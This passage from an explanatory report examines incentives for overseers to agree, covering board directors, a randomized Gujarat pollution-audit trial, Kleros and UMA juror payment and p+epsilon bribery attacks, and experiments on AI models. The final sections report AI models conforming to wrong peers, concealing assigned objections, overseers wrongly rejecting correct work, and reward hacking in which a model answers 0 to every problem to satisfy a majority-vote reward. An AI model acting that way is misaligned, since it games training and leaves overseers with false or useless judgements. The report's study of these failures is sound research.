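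Dissenting directors were more likely than others to leave the company whose proposal they had opposed. Once Du and colleagues accounted for the power of the controlling shareholder, dissenters were more likely than others to stay at their other companies, but this advantage was smaller where that shareholder was powerful. In many Chinese companies, the controlling shareholder decides who joins the board, so minority shareholders may welcome an outspoken director but be unable to appoint one.

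The two studies cover overlapping years but disagree on whether dissenters gain or lose seats overall. Jiang and colleagues covered a longer period and had individual directors' votes on the same proposal, while Du and colleagues tracked seats for two years after an opinion. Du and colleagues also could not rule out that dissenters moved to fewer but larger companies. The findings on incentives are easier to reconcile. Publicity lets a director build a reputation with investors and regulators, but that reputation leads to another seat only if the person choosing the new director wants independent oversight.

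A market like this could gradually drive out dissenting directors, even while investors approve of them. Of the 138 opinions, 67 date from 2006 and only two each from 2008 and 2009. That decline might mean directors had learned to keep quiet, or that companies had stopped bringing them proposals they would oppose.

### Changing who pays the auditor

None of these researchers could take the power to hire away from the people who held it. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues did so for two years, in an experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit an audit from a private firm. They left 240 plants under the ordinary system, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and randomly chose the other 233 for a reformed one with four parts:

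- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and nearly twice the usual price.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where.
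- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

The accuracy bonus also paid auditors for agreement, in this case with a back-check. Unlike a yes man, the auditor had no hint of the figure to match, because the back-check usually came after the audit and was done by people the plant had not hired. The best way to guess the figure was to take an honest reading. The scheme was imperfect because the score averaged the gaps over nine pollutants, so overstating one could offset understating another.

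The table compares auditors' readings with independent measurements of the same pollutants at the end of the second year.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Independent readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, or false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end misreporting. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had levels of soot and other particles in the air between 75% and 100% of the limit, while independent readings placed only 19% in that range. Under the reformed system, auditors still placed 39% of plants there, compared with 14% in the independent readings.

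In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's work under the two. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, where the plant could no longer dismiss the auditor. Because this difference appeared within the same firms, the result is not explained by better auditors being more willing to join the reformed system.

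### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues arranged a separate survey of emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The legal limit was 30, which indicates how dirty the worst plants were.

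Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the ordinary system also account for part of the overall reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above it. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it found pollution less than one and a half times the limit.

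Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They stress that both figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about the harm each unit of pollution does.

### Why the trial cannot separate its parts

Every plant in the reformed system received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would have left groups too small for useful estimates. Some parts would also have made little sense alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and continue to invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

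Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling during the first year as the plants cleaned up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the auditors' bonus began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, provided that nothing else changed for the first group at the same time. Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the bonus separately from the rest of the reform, so they treat this evidence as weaker than the main result.

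Near the end of the trial, the researchers began back-checking some plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors had not expected it. Audit firms that had recently experienced a back-check then reported more accurately at those plants. The evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the risk of exposure had an effect even when the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

The result may also weaken with time. Two years is long enough for auditors to learn the rules, but perhaps not for the people doing the back-checks to begin colluding with the auditors. In other fields, a new auditor may need a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments of more than one year.

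In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they also bar auditors from projects with which they or their firms have personal, financial or professional links. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central or pooled fund, so that the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. The Gujarat trial combined random assignment with such a fund, so its results do not show how well random assignment will work without one.

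## Working systems that pay jurors for matching the majority

The auditors in Gujarat earned more when they matched readings that other people had taken independently. Kleros and UMA, two online systems for settling disputes, pay jurors for matching one another and have no independent reading to check their answers against. Both run on blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. A program on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out automatically, but it cannot check whether a freelancer built the website a client ordered, so people have to decide.

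### From a coin to a court

The design goes back to SchellingCoin, a token that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed to reward truthful answers. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) illustrates it with the question of whether it rained in Paris this morning. Every coin holder votes yes or no in secret. Those in the majority gain 10% more coins, and the rest lose 10% of theirs.

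Kleros is a court built on this idea. People who want to be jurors deposit a stake of tokens, and the system draws a jury at random, favoring those with larger stakes. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling earn a fee, keep their stake, and receive part of the stakes of those who voted differently. Cases can be appealed to larger juries, and pay depends on the last ruling, so early jurors are trying to match people the system has not yet drawn. This makes collusion harder, which matters because Kleros cannot stop jurors from communicating.

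UMA settles bets for Polymarket, a website where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Once the outcome seems clear, someone (the primary agent) proposes it and posts a bond, typically $750 (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*). If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it stands. A first challenge normally resets the question, and a second sends it to a vote among holders of UMA's token, who are the overseers. They have one vote per token, and an outcome needs 65% to pass. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

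### Why truth might win, and why it might not

The table shows what a SchellingCoin holder gains or loses.

| | Most holders say it rained | Most holders say it was dry |
|---|---|---|
| Holder says it rained | +10% | −10% |
| Holder says it was dry | −10% | +10% |

The designers' argument that jurors will vote for the truth relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to think of it too. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there offered no greater reward than meeting elsewhere, but it was a well-known meeting place. Lesaege and colleagues expect the truth to be a focal point too. Strangers who all know that it rained have an obvious answer in common, but to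 lie they would have to agree on which lie to tell. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) attributes similar reasoning to both systems, in which voters should ask what the majority will decide. Kleros argues that this leads them to the "honest and fair" outcome.

But the payoffs in the table don't depend on the actual weather. Suppose the forecast predicted rain and a holder in Paris saw none. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that most others will trust the forecast, saying "rain" earns her an average of 0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 10% = 4%, and telling the truth loses her an average of 4%. If everyone follows the forecast, nobody gains by deviating, so the vote is in an uninformative equilibrium.

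Any other shared cue could replace the forecast, such as a moderator's remark or the known opinion of a large token holder. Kleros's rules are another example. Jurors should refuse to rule on cases connected with illegal activity, but "refuse to arbitrate" is an option on the ballot, so a juror gains by choosing it only if it wins. Truth is the strongest cue when it is easy to check and everyone knows that the others have checked it. Even then, truth did not prevail in the "Truth by Consensus" experiment, where most of the group stood to gain from a false record.

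Voters also have a reason to copy the apparent favourite because checking takes time. Suppose a voter wins $5 if she matches the majority and loses $5 if she doesn't. Studying the question takes 20 minutes, worth $4 of her time, and gives her a 95% chance of matching. Copying the apparent favourite takes no time and gives her a 90% chance. On average she earns $4 by copying and, after subtracting the value of her time, $0.50 by studying.

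### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buterin also described an attack on such systems, the p+epsilon bribe. Suppose a juror earns an amount *p* for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay *p* plus a small extra, *ε*, to anyone who votes for the attacker's side if that side loses. With *p* at 10 tokens and *ε* at 1, a juror's earnings are:

| | Attacker's side loses | Attacker's side wins |
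|---|---|---|
| Juror votes against the attacker | 10 | 0 |
| Juror votes for the attacker | 11 | 10 |

Voting for the attacker pays better in both columns. If all the jurors see this, the attacker's side wins and the attacker owes nothing, because the bribe is due only if that side loses. The attacker still has to show that the money exists, for example by locking it in a program on the blockchain. On a jury of 15, at most seven jurors can vote for the attacker and lose, so 77 tokens would be enough. The only juror without this incentive is one who knows that their vote will decide the case, since they earn 10 tokens either way.

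Kleros makes the attack more expensive through appeals. If all but one juror take the bribe and an appeal then vindicates the holdout, the holdout collects the others' deposits. Attackers have to offer every juror more than this prize, so the sum they must lock up grows roughly with the square of the jury's size, from at least six deposits for three jurors to at least 870 for 30. They can avoid this cost by paying only those who vote in the last round, but jurors who expect an appeal then have no guarantee of being paid.

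Kleros saw such bribes in a pilot called Doges on Trial, in which jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Attackers submitted pictures of cats. According to *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, attackers who simply promised money won few votes. When a program guaranteed the bribe, about one vote in five went to the attacker, although purely self-interested jurors should all have accepted. In the largest case, the attacker lost the final round by 98 votes to 24.

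These figures are less reassuring than they look. The 163 votes represent far fewer independent decisions, because the jurors' tokens came from only 49 addresses and most jurors who voted more than once on bribed cases either always took the bribe or always refused it. Kleros suggests that early jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, or may not have thought the bribe worth the effort to understand. Several jurors said the bribe was too small. Judging a picture of a cat is also easy, and a bribe might work better in cases where honest jurors disagree.

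### Polymarket's disputes

Most bets on Polymarket end without a challenge. Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or 1%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. Even fewer reach a vote, and Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets did so over 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

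The number of disputes has nevertheless grown quickly. The Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed bets between January and mid-May 2026. That was already more than in all of 2025, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Bloomberg counted 230 contracts that UMA settled in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

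Bloomberg valued the April contracts at more than $1 billion. That figure is trading volume, which counts a share again each time it changes hands, so the votes moved less money than that. Market Briefs' figure of roughly $5 billion covers close to 2,000 contracts over a whole year.

In August 2025, UMA restricted who may propose outcomes for Polymarket. Nechepurenko explains that the newer, "managed" version of UMA's system can limit proposals to approved addresses, but cautions that the current list does not show who could propose in the past. Anyone who holds the token can still vote.

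A limit on proposers addresses the common problem of premature proposals. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a verdict of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it. More careful proposers could prevent many of these disputes but would not change what voters gain by agreeing with each other.

### Judges with bets on the case

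A few wallets, or blockchain accounts, hold most of the votes. The Journal found that the ten largest controlled more than half the votes in most disputes. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, put the top five's share at 45.6% and the top 13's at more than 65%, enough to pass any outcome. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

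The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Barron's found voters with active bets in 36 of 50 disputes randomly sampled over four months, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The difference between the two rates is too large to be explained by chance, but the analyses covered different periods and may have used different methods to link wallets to bets.

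Someone who honestly believes the answer is yes will both bet on yes and vote for it, so a vote that matches a bet does not prove corruption. The temptation to vote dishonestly to win a bet depends on how much influence the voter has over the result. Suppose a voter would lose $100 by ending up in the minority and $5,000 if the bet failed. Voting with the bet against the expected majority pays only if it raises the chance of winning the bet by more than two percentage points. Few small holders have that much influence, but a large one may.

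UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed the results. Polymarket argues that the threat of losing stake deters people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, told the Journal that the choice was between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money on a question have a reason to study it, but they also have a reason to persuade others of the answer that pays them.

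The protection that Polymarket describes weakens when a voter can control the result. UMA's design relies on the cost of buying enough tokens exceeding any possible profit, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simple condition:

stake needed = possible gain from a false result / share of votes needed to control it

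If a false result could earn an attacker $650,000 and control takes 65% of the vote, voters must together stake at least $1 million to keep the attack from being profitable. Using the total value of open bets as the possible gain, Liu and colleagues found that UMA's stake was too small in 24 of 3,029 disputed markets. That total probably overstates the gain, because an attacker could rarely buy every losing share. But the comparison also overstates the penalty, because UMA treats the winning vote as correct. An attacker who wins forfeits no stake and loses money only if the token's price falls.

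Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal a suspect vote to a trusted reviewer, who could take stake from a dishonest majority. They would also pay voters enough to cover the cost of checking. They estimate from simulations that, if checking costs each voter $1 on average, about $120 per dispute would be enough in 99% of the markets that UMA's stake could secure. They assume that each question has a definite answer.

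### When the question has no clear answer

Some of the largest disputes are about the meaning of a word. One Polymarket bet asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces did not match. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that more than $200 million changed hands. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the final vote was "No". Traders complained that the judgement was subjective and that power was concentrated, and Lambur denied any manipulation.

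In such a case, voters cannot simply converge on the truth, because honest people disagree about what it is. Voters can still try to predict each other's votes, and traders can try to predict them too. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* describes a trader who admitted to betting on how UMA would vote instead of on the facts.

A $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how visible the cues can be. Trump said they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. UMA's ballots are sealed, but voters debate openly on the chat service Discord while trading continues. After a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" there, the odds of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of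 voters switched sides, and the market resolved to "No". They may have been guessing the new majority, or they may have thought Polymarket was entitled to interpret its own rules.

### Three explanations for near-unanimous votes

In June 2026, UMA voters voted on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, had sold any by 31 May. The company had sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and traders disagreed fiercely about whether it counted. Yet 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

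Votes can be this lopsided because the case is easy. The many "too early" verdicts suggest easy cases are common, since these verdicts often require little more than reading the rules and checking a date. Wen and colleagues also found that an AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, reached the same answer as UMA in 232 of 259 disputed markets, using only information from before the decision. However, the sample included any market with at least one dispute, so some may never have gone to a vote. The model may also have found reports of which side was likely to win.

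Voters might instead be guessing the majority, or a few large holders might be deciding the result, and these two explanations can reinforce each other. If 13 wallets can pass any outcome and a small holder knows what they favour, voting with them is the safest way to protect a stake. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer. They cite a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Liu and colleagues report that it resolved to "Yes" even though public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed, so even an easy case can produce a false result.

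The tally alone cannot separate the three explanations, but other evidence could.

| Evidence | If the case is easy | If voters guess the majority | If large holders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' private answers before the debate | Nearly all match the result | Many differ from the votes the same people later cast | Large holders' answers or bets predict the result better than other voters' answers |
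| Votes when nobody knows what large holders favour | Still nearly unanimous | Split, or follow another public cue | Small holders may split, but the large holders' side still wins |
| Answers from outside experts on a flat fee | Nearly all match the result | Differ when the popular guess is wrong | Differ when large holders back a wrong answer |

Blockchain records show how each wallet voted and, where researchers can link the accounts, what its owner had bet. Researchers could therefore compare voters with and without a bet on the same question, much as Jiang and colleagues compared directors voting on the same proposal. Private answers would be harder to obtain, because researchers would have to ask voters before the debate opened what they believed and what they expected the majority to say.

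Lambur's claim that conflicted votes changed nothing is also partly testable. A recount without those votes would show whether they supplied the winning margin, but not whether they influenced voters who followed them.

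## Experiments with AI: people checking models, models checking models, and training on agreement

Blockchain records show how jurors voted, but not how the same jurors would have voted without hearing anyone else's opinion. In experiments with AI, researchers can make that comparison by presenting the same case twice and changing only what the overseer sees. They have studied people who receive advice from an AI and AI models that read other verdicts before judging, and they have trained models by rewarding agreement. In the experiments on people, participants' concern about appearances led them to agree with the AI too little, not too much.

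### People who use AI while others watch

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories. Workers first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would later score each worker, and the scores would help decide who received a second job at double the pay.

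Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist would see only their percentage of correct final answers, and in 26.2% when the specialist would also see how often they had switched. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Those whose switching would be shown spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch.

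Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, since the AI alone was right 85% of the time. Like the subjects in the urn experiments, they gave their own evidence too much weight, and an audience made this worse.

The workers had some reason to worry, although they knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate each person would be at the same task with the same AI. When Almog asked returning workers to rate others, they marked people down for using the AI, even though their own pay depended only on accuracy. Three extra switches lowered a person's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers who expected public feedback to mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to ask for praise of their confidence in their own judgement, so they apparently feared looking unsure of themselves. Telling both the specialist and the workers that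 every worker had a good record did not help.

Almog describes the decision with a simple rule. Workers switch when their confidence in their own answer is below

*κ* − *λ*

where *κ* is the chance that the AI is right and *λ* is the penalty they expect for one switch, measured in wrong answers. With no penalty and *κ* at 85%, they switch whenever they are less than 85% sure. If each switch costs a third of a wrong answer, roughly what the returning workers charged, the cutoff falls to 52%. A worker who is 70% sure then keeps an answer that they would have done better to change.

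The same rule describes pay for agreement. If the evaluator rewards switching, *λ* is negative, and workers accept recommendations even when their own evidence is better. Accuracy falls in both cases. A principal who wants good judgement should therefore score the final answers and ignore how often they matched the AI's.

The effect does not require money. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier online experiment in which 220 people did a similar task and earned a bonus only for accuracy. Everyone joined a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won, and nothing said on the call could affect their pay. Half of them knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their AI use with the average. They used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate.

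An audience need not push people away from AI. Almog points to a study of child protection workers that found gains from an AI tool. Their managers had encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, which may have removed the stigma of using it.

### Overriding the algorithm to look skilled

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows why a fully rational worker might override good advice. The algorithm is the primary agent, and the firm can see its forecast. The worker is the overseer, who either confirms or overrides the forecast. Workers know whether they are high-skill, with better information than the algorithm, or low-skill, with worse information.

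The firm would like low-skill workers to follow the algorithm and high-skill workers to report their own signals. As in the earlier model of overseers who know their own ability, this cannot last, because overriding the algorithm would then prove that a worker is skilled. Low-skill workers therefore override it some of the time to look skilled.

Suppose the algorithm is right 75% of the time, high-skill workers 90% and low-skill workers 60%, and that half of the workers are high-skill. When a low-skill worker's signal contradicts the algorithm, the algorithm is twice as likely as the worker to be right. The worker still overrides it about two times in three. The table shows how much the firm loses as a result.

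| Who makes the forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 75% |
| Workers without an algorithm | 75% |
| Workers with an algorithm, in equilibrium | 77.5% |
| Workers with an algorithm, if the low-skilled always followed it | 82.5% |

The firm gets only a third of the improvement that the combination could bring. Weitzner finds that in some cases workers with access to the algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone.

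Without an algorithm, workers in this model report honestly, because the firm can judge them only by whether they turn out to be right. The algorithm lets the firm also judge them by whether they override it. A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse, because overriding it is less risky and, since high-skill workers disagree with it more often, looks more like a sign of skill.

Weitzner cites research on bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Weitzner's model can explain that result, but so can ordinary mistakes. The Upwork experiment is better evidence that reputation matters, because only the evaluator's view of the worker changed. But its workers seemed to fear looking unsure more than looking unskilled, and the video call affected people who had no job to protect, so Weitzner's mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

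### Models that see other answers first

When an AI model is the overseer, researchers can ask it a question, show it what others supposedly answered, and ask again. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) did this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* with 2,500 multiple-choice questions and four small open-weight models. After its first answer, each model saw messages from six simulated peers, who gave answers without reasons, such as "I go with (B)".

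| What the six peers said | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three wrong in different ways | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | |
| All right | | 51.5% |

Harmful revisions were 47 percentage points more common when peers were unanimously wrong than when peers were mixed, while helpful revisions were only 19 points more common when peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but two features of the design exaggerate the difference. The mixed group already leaned toward the truth, because the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had at most one. Also, models could make helpful revisions only on questions they had first got wrong, which were probably harder.

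The rates under unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together, but the risk is still considerable. If a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100 and its peers' accuracy is unrelated to its own, then at these rates unanimous peers must be right about 65% of the time to avoid lowering its accuracy.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong, but it also corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right. Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%. A low conformity rate is therefore no proof of good judgement, since Gemma rarely followed its peers even when they were right.

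A model that cannot check an answer has reason to give weight to six people who agree, just as Carol had reason to follow Ann and Bob, so following a wrong majority is not always a mistake. A model is harder to defend when it responds to who the peers are even though their identity is irrelevant. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven unanimous peers and varied only the peers' labels.

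When peers had no group label, the models adopted their wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. These averages cover several kinds of group. With the meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green", the rates were 16.4% for the model's own group and 4.2% for the other. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

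A single ally greatly reduces conformity in people but did little to reduce it in these models. When the ally belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, conformity did not change. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%, even though the ally was right.

Soffer and colleagues found far lower rates than Qu and colleagues did. The two groups used different models, questions and prompts, and a result from one set-up may be a poor guide to another.

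### Private objections and senior reviewers

When a model revises its answer, it may have changed its judgement or only what it reports. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, separated the two by assigning private views in advance. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 AI agents were given a reason to oppose a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office, and then discussed it with the others. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the opponents kept their objection out of the discussion. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose substantially in at most 26% of scenarios after an extra participant openly objected.

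The agents were told to "fit in", which makes the result less surprising. But conformity was still between 52% and 92% without those instructions and without the suggestion that everyone else agreed. The measure was also broad enough to count a neutral remark as conformity. These agents were playing assigned characters, and the experiment does not show that a model would hide a conclusion it had reached from evidence.

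Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight newer models on work closer to that of a real overseer. In one task, AI agents decided whether a scientific conference should accept a paper. They could read the whole paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it. The agents' final decision followed the three vague reviews in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

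Much of this was not conformity, because the models often disagreed with the conference even when they saw only the paper. The reviews added 17 percentage points on average, from nothing for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for GLM-5.3. Telling the models to decide independently and not to count votes reduced the overall figure to 28% and eliminated the added effect of the reviews.

Each decision passed through two agents. The first read a paper and its reviews and made a recommendation. The second read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. It agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a second review can matter only when the reviewers disagree, so this one had almost no effect on the decisions. The agreement does not prove that the second agent copied the first, because both had read the same material.

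The models did much better when they could check a claim. In another task, Xie and colleagues inserted a false procedural claim into one lawyer's argument and had the models write court rulings from the case records. The record contradicted the claim, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated it as true. A principal may therefore get more independence from an AI overseer by giving it something to check than by telling it to be independent, although instructions also helped in the reviewing task.

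### Wrong together without copying

AI judges can also agree on a wrong answer without seeing each other's votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Each model voted separately on 1,000 pairs, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

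If the nine judges made unrelated mistakes, all of them would almost never be wrong at once. In fact, all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli measured the overlap with a standard formula from survey research:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel carried the information of

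9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. More judges would barely help. However large *k* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Judges with the same individual accuracy but unrelated errors would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two other sets of questions the shortfall was smaller, at 14 and 8 percentage points, but the best single judge beat the panel on both. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers. Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it seemed, since unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

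Human annotators' errors on the same questions were more independent, and their votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their majority defined the right answer. Many of the pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Correlated error and conformity need different remedies. Hiding the other verdicts prevents judges from copying, but Kohli's judges never saw one another's verdicts and were still wrong together. To reduce correlated error, a principal would need judges that reason differently or have different evidence, and using several developers' models did not achieve this. Correlated error also makes rewarding agreement more dangerous, because judges could earn the full reward for a mistake they all share.

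### Overseers that reject correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a confident account of the work made AI overseers less likely to approve it, the opposite of what people who worry about AI oversight often expect. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the overseers could always see a customer review that exposed any error. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same while making the record of how the assistant had done the work more elaborate. The most elaborate version included a false claim that the assistant had checked the requirement it had broken.

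The overseers still rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more of the correct ones as the record grew. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%.

Suppose this model checks 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and catches all ten. With no record of the work, it raises 62 objections, of which 52 are mistaken. With the elaborate record, it raises 96, of which 86 are mistaken. Because it then objects to almost every recommendation, its objections are almost no help in identifying the wrong ones.

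The overseers made wrongful rejections partly because they could not tell which restaurant each review described. Labelling the reviews made these rejections much less common, though longer records still caused some. The two most advanced models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, hardly changed their behaviour in any condition.

The overseers had instructions to act as independent quality reviewers and knew that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have made them more suspicious. They could also always see the evidence they needed, so the experiment does not show how they would treat an error that the record did not reveal.

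### Paying a model to agree with itself

None of these overseers earned anything by agreeing. Training can change that, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The usual method for teaching models to reason rewards answers that match a key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method for questions with no key, which uses the model's own majority vote instead:

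1. The model answers the same question several times, for example 16. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program groups the responses by their final answer.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is true.
4. Each response earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
5. Training makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and those that scored below it less likely.

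The idea is reasonable because a majority is often more accurate than a single response. But it is also the most literal way to reward agreement, since a response earns a reward only if it matches the majority.

A common version of the fifth step, called group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The table shows how this affects dissent in a group of 16.

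| Responses that match the majority | Score for matching | Score for dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

The penalty for dissenting grows as more responses agree, and a lone dissenting response scores −3.87 even if it is the only correct one. Once all 16 responses agree, every score is zero, so that question no longer changes the model.

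### The model that answered 0

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model can defeat this reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem, because it then always agrees with itself.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues saw a similar collapse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on science questions with majority vote as the reward. Its results improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps as the model converged on a single output that kept agreement high.

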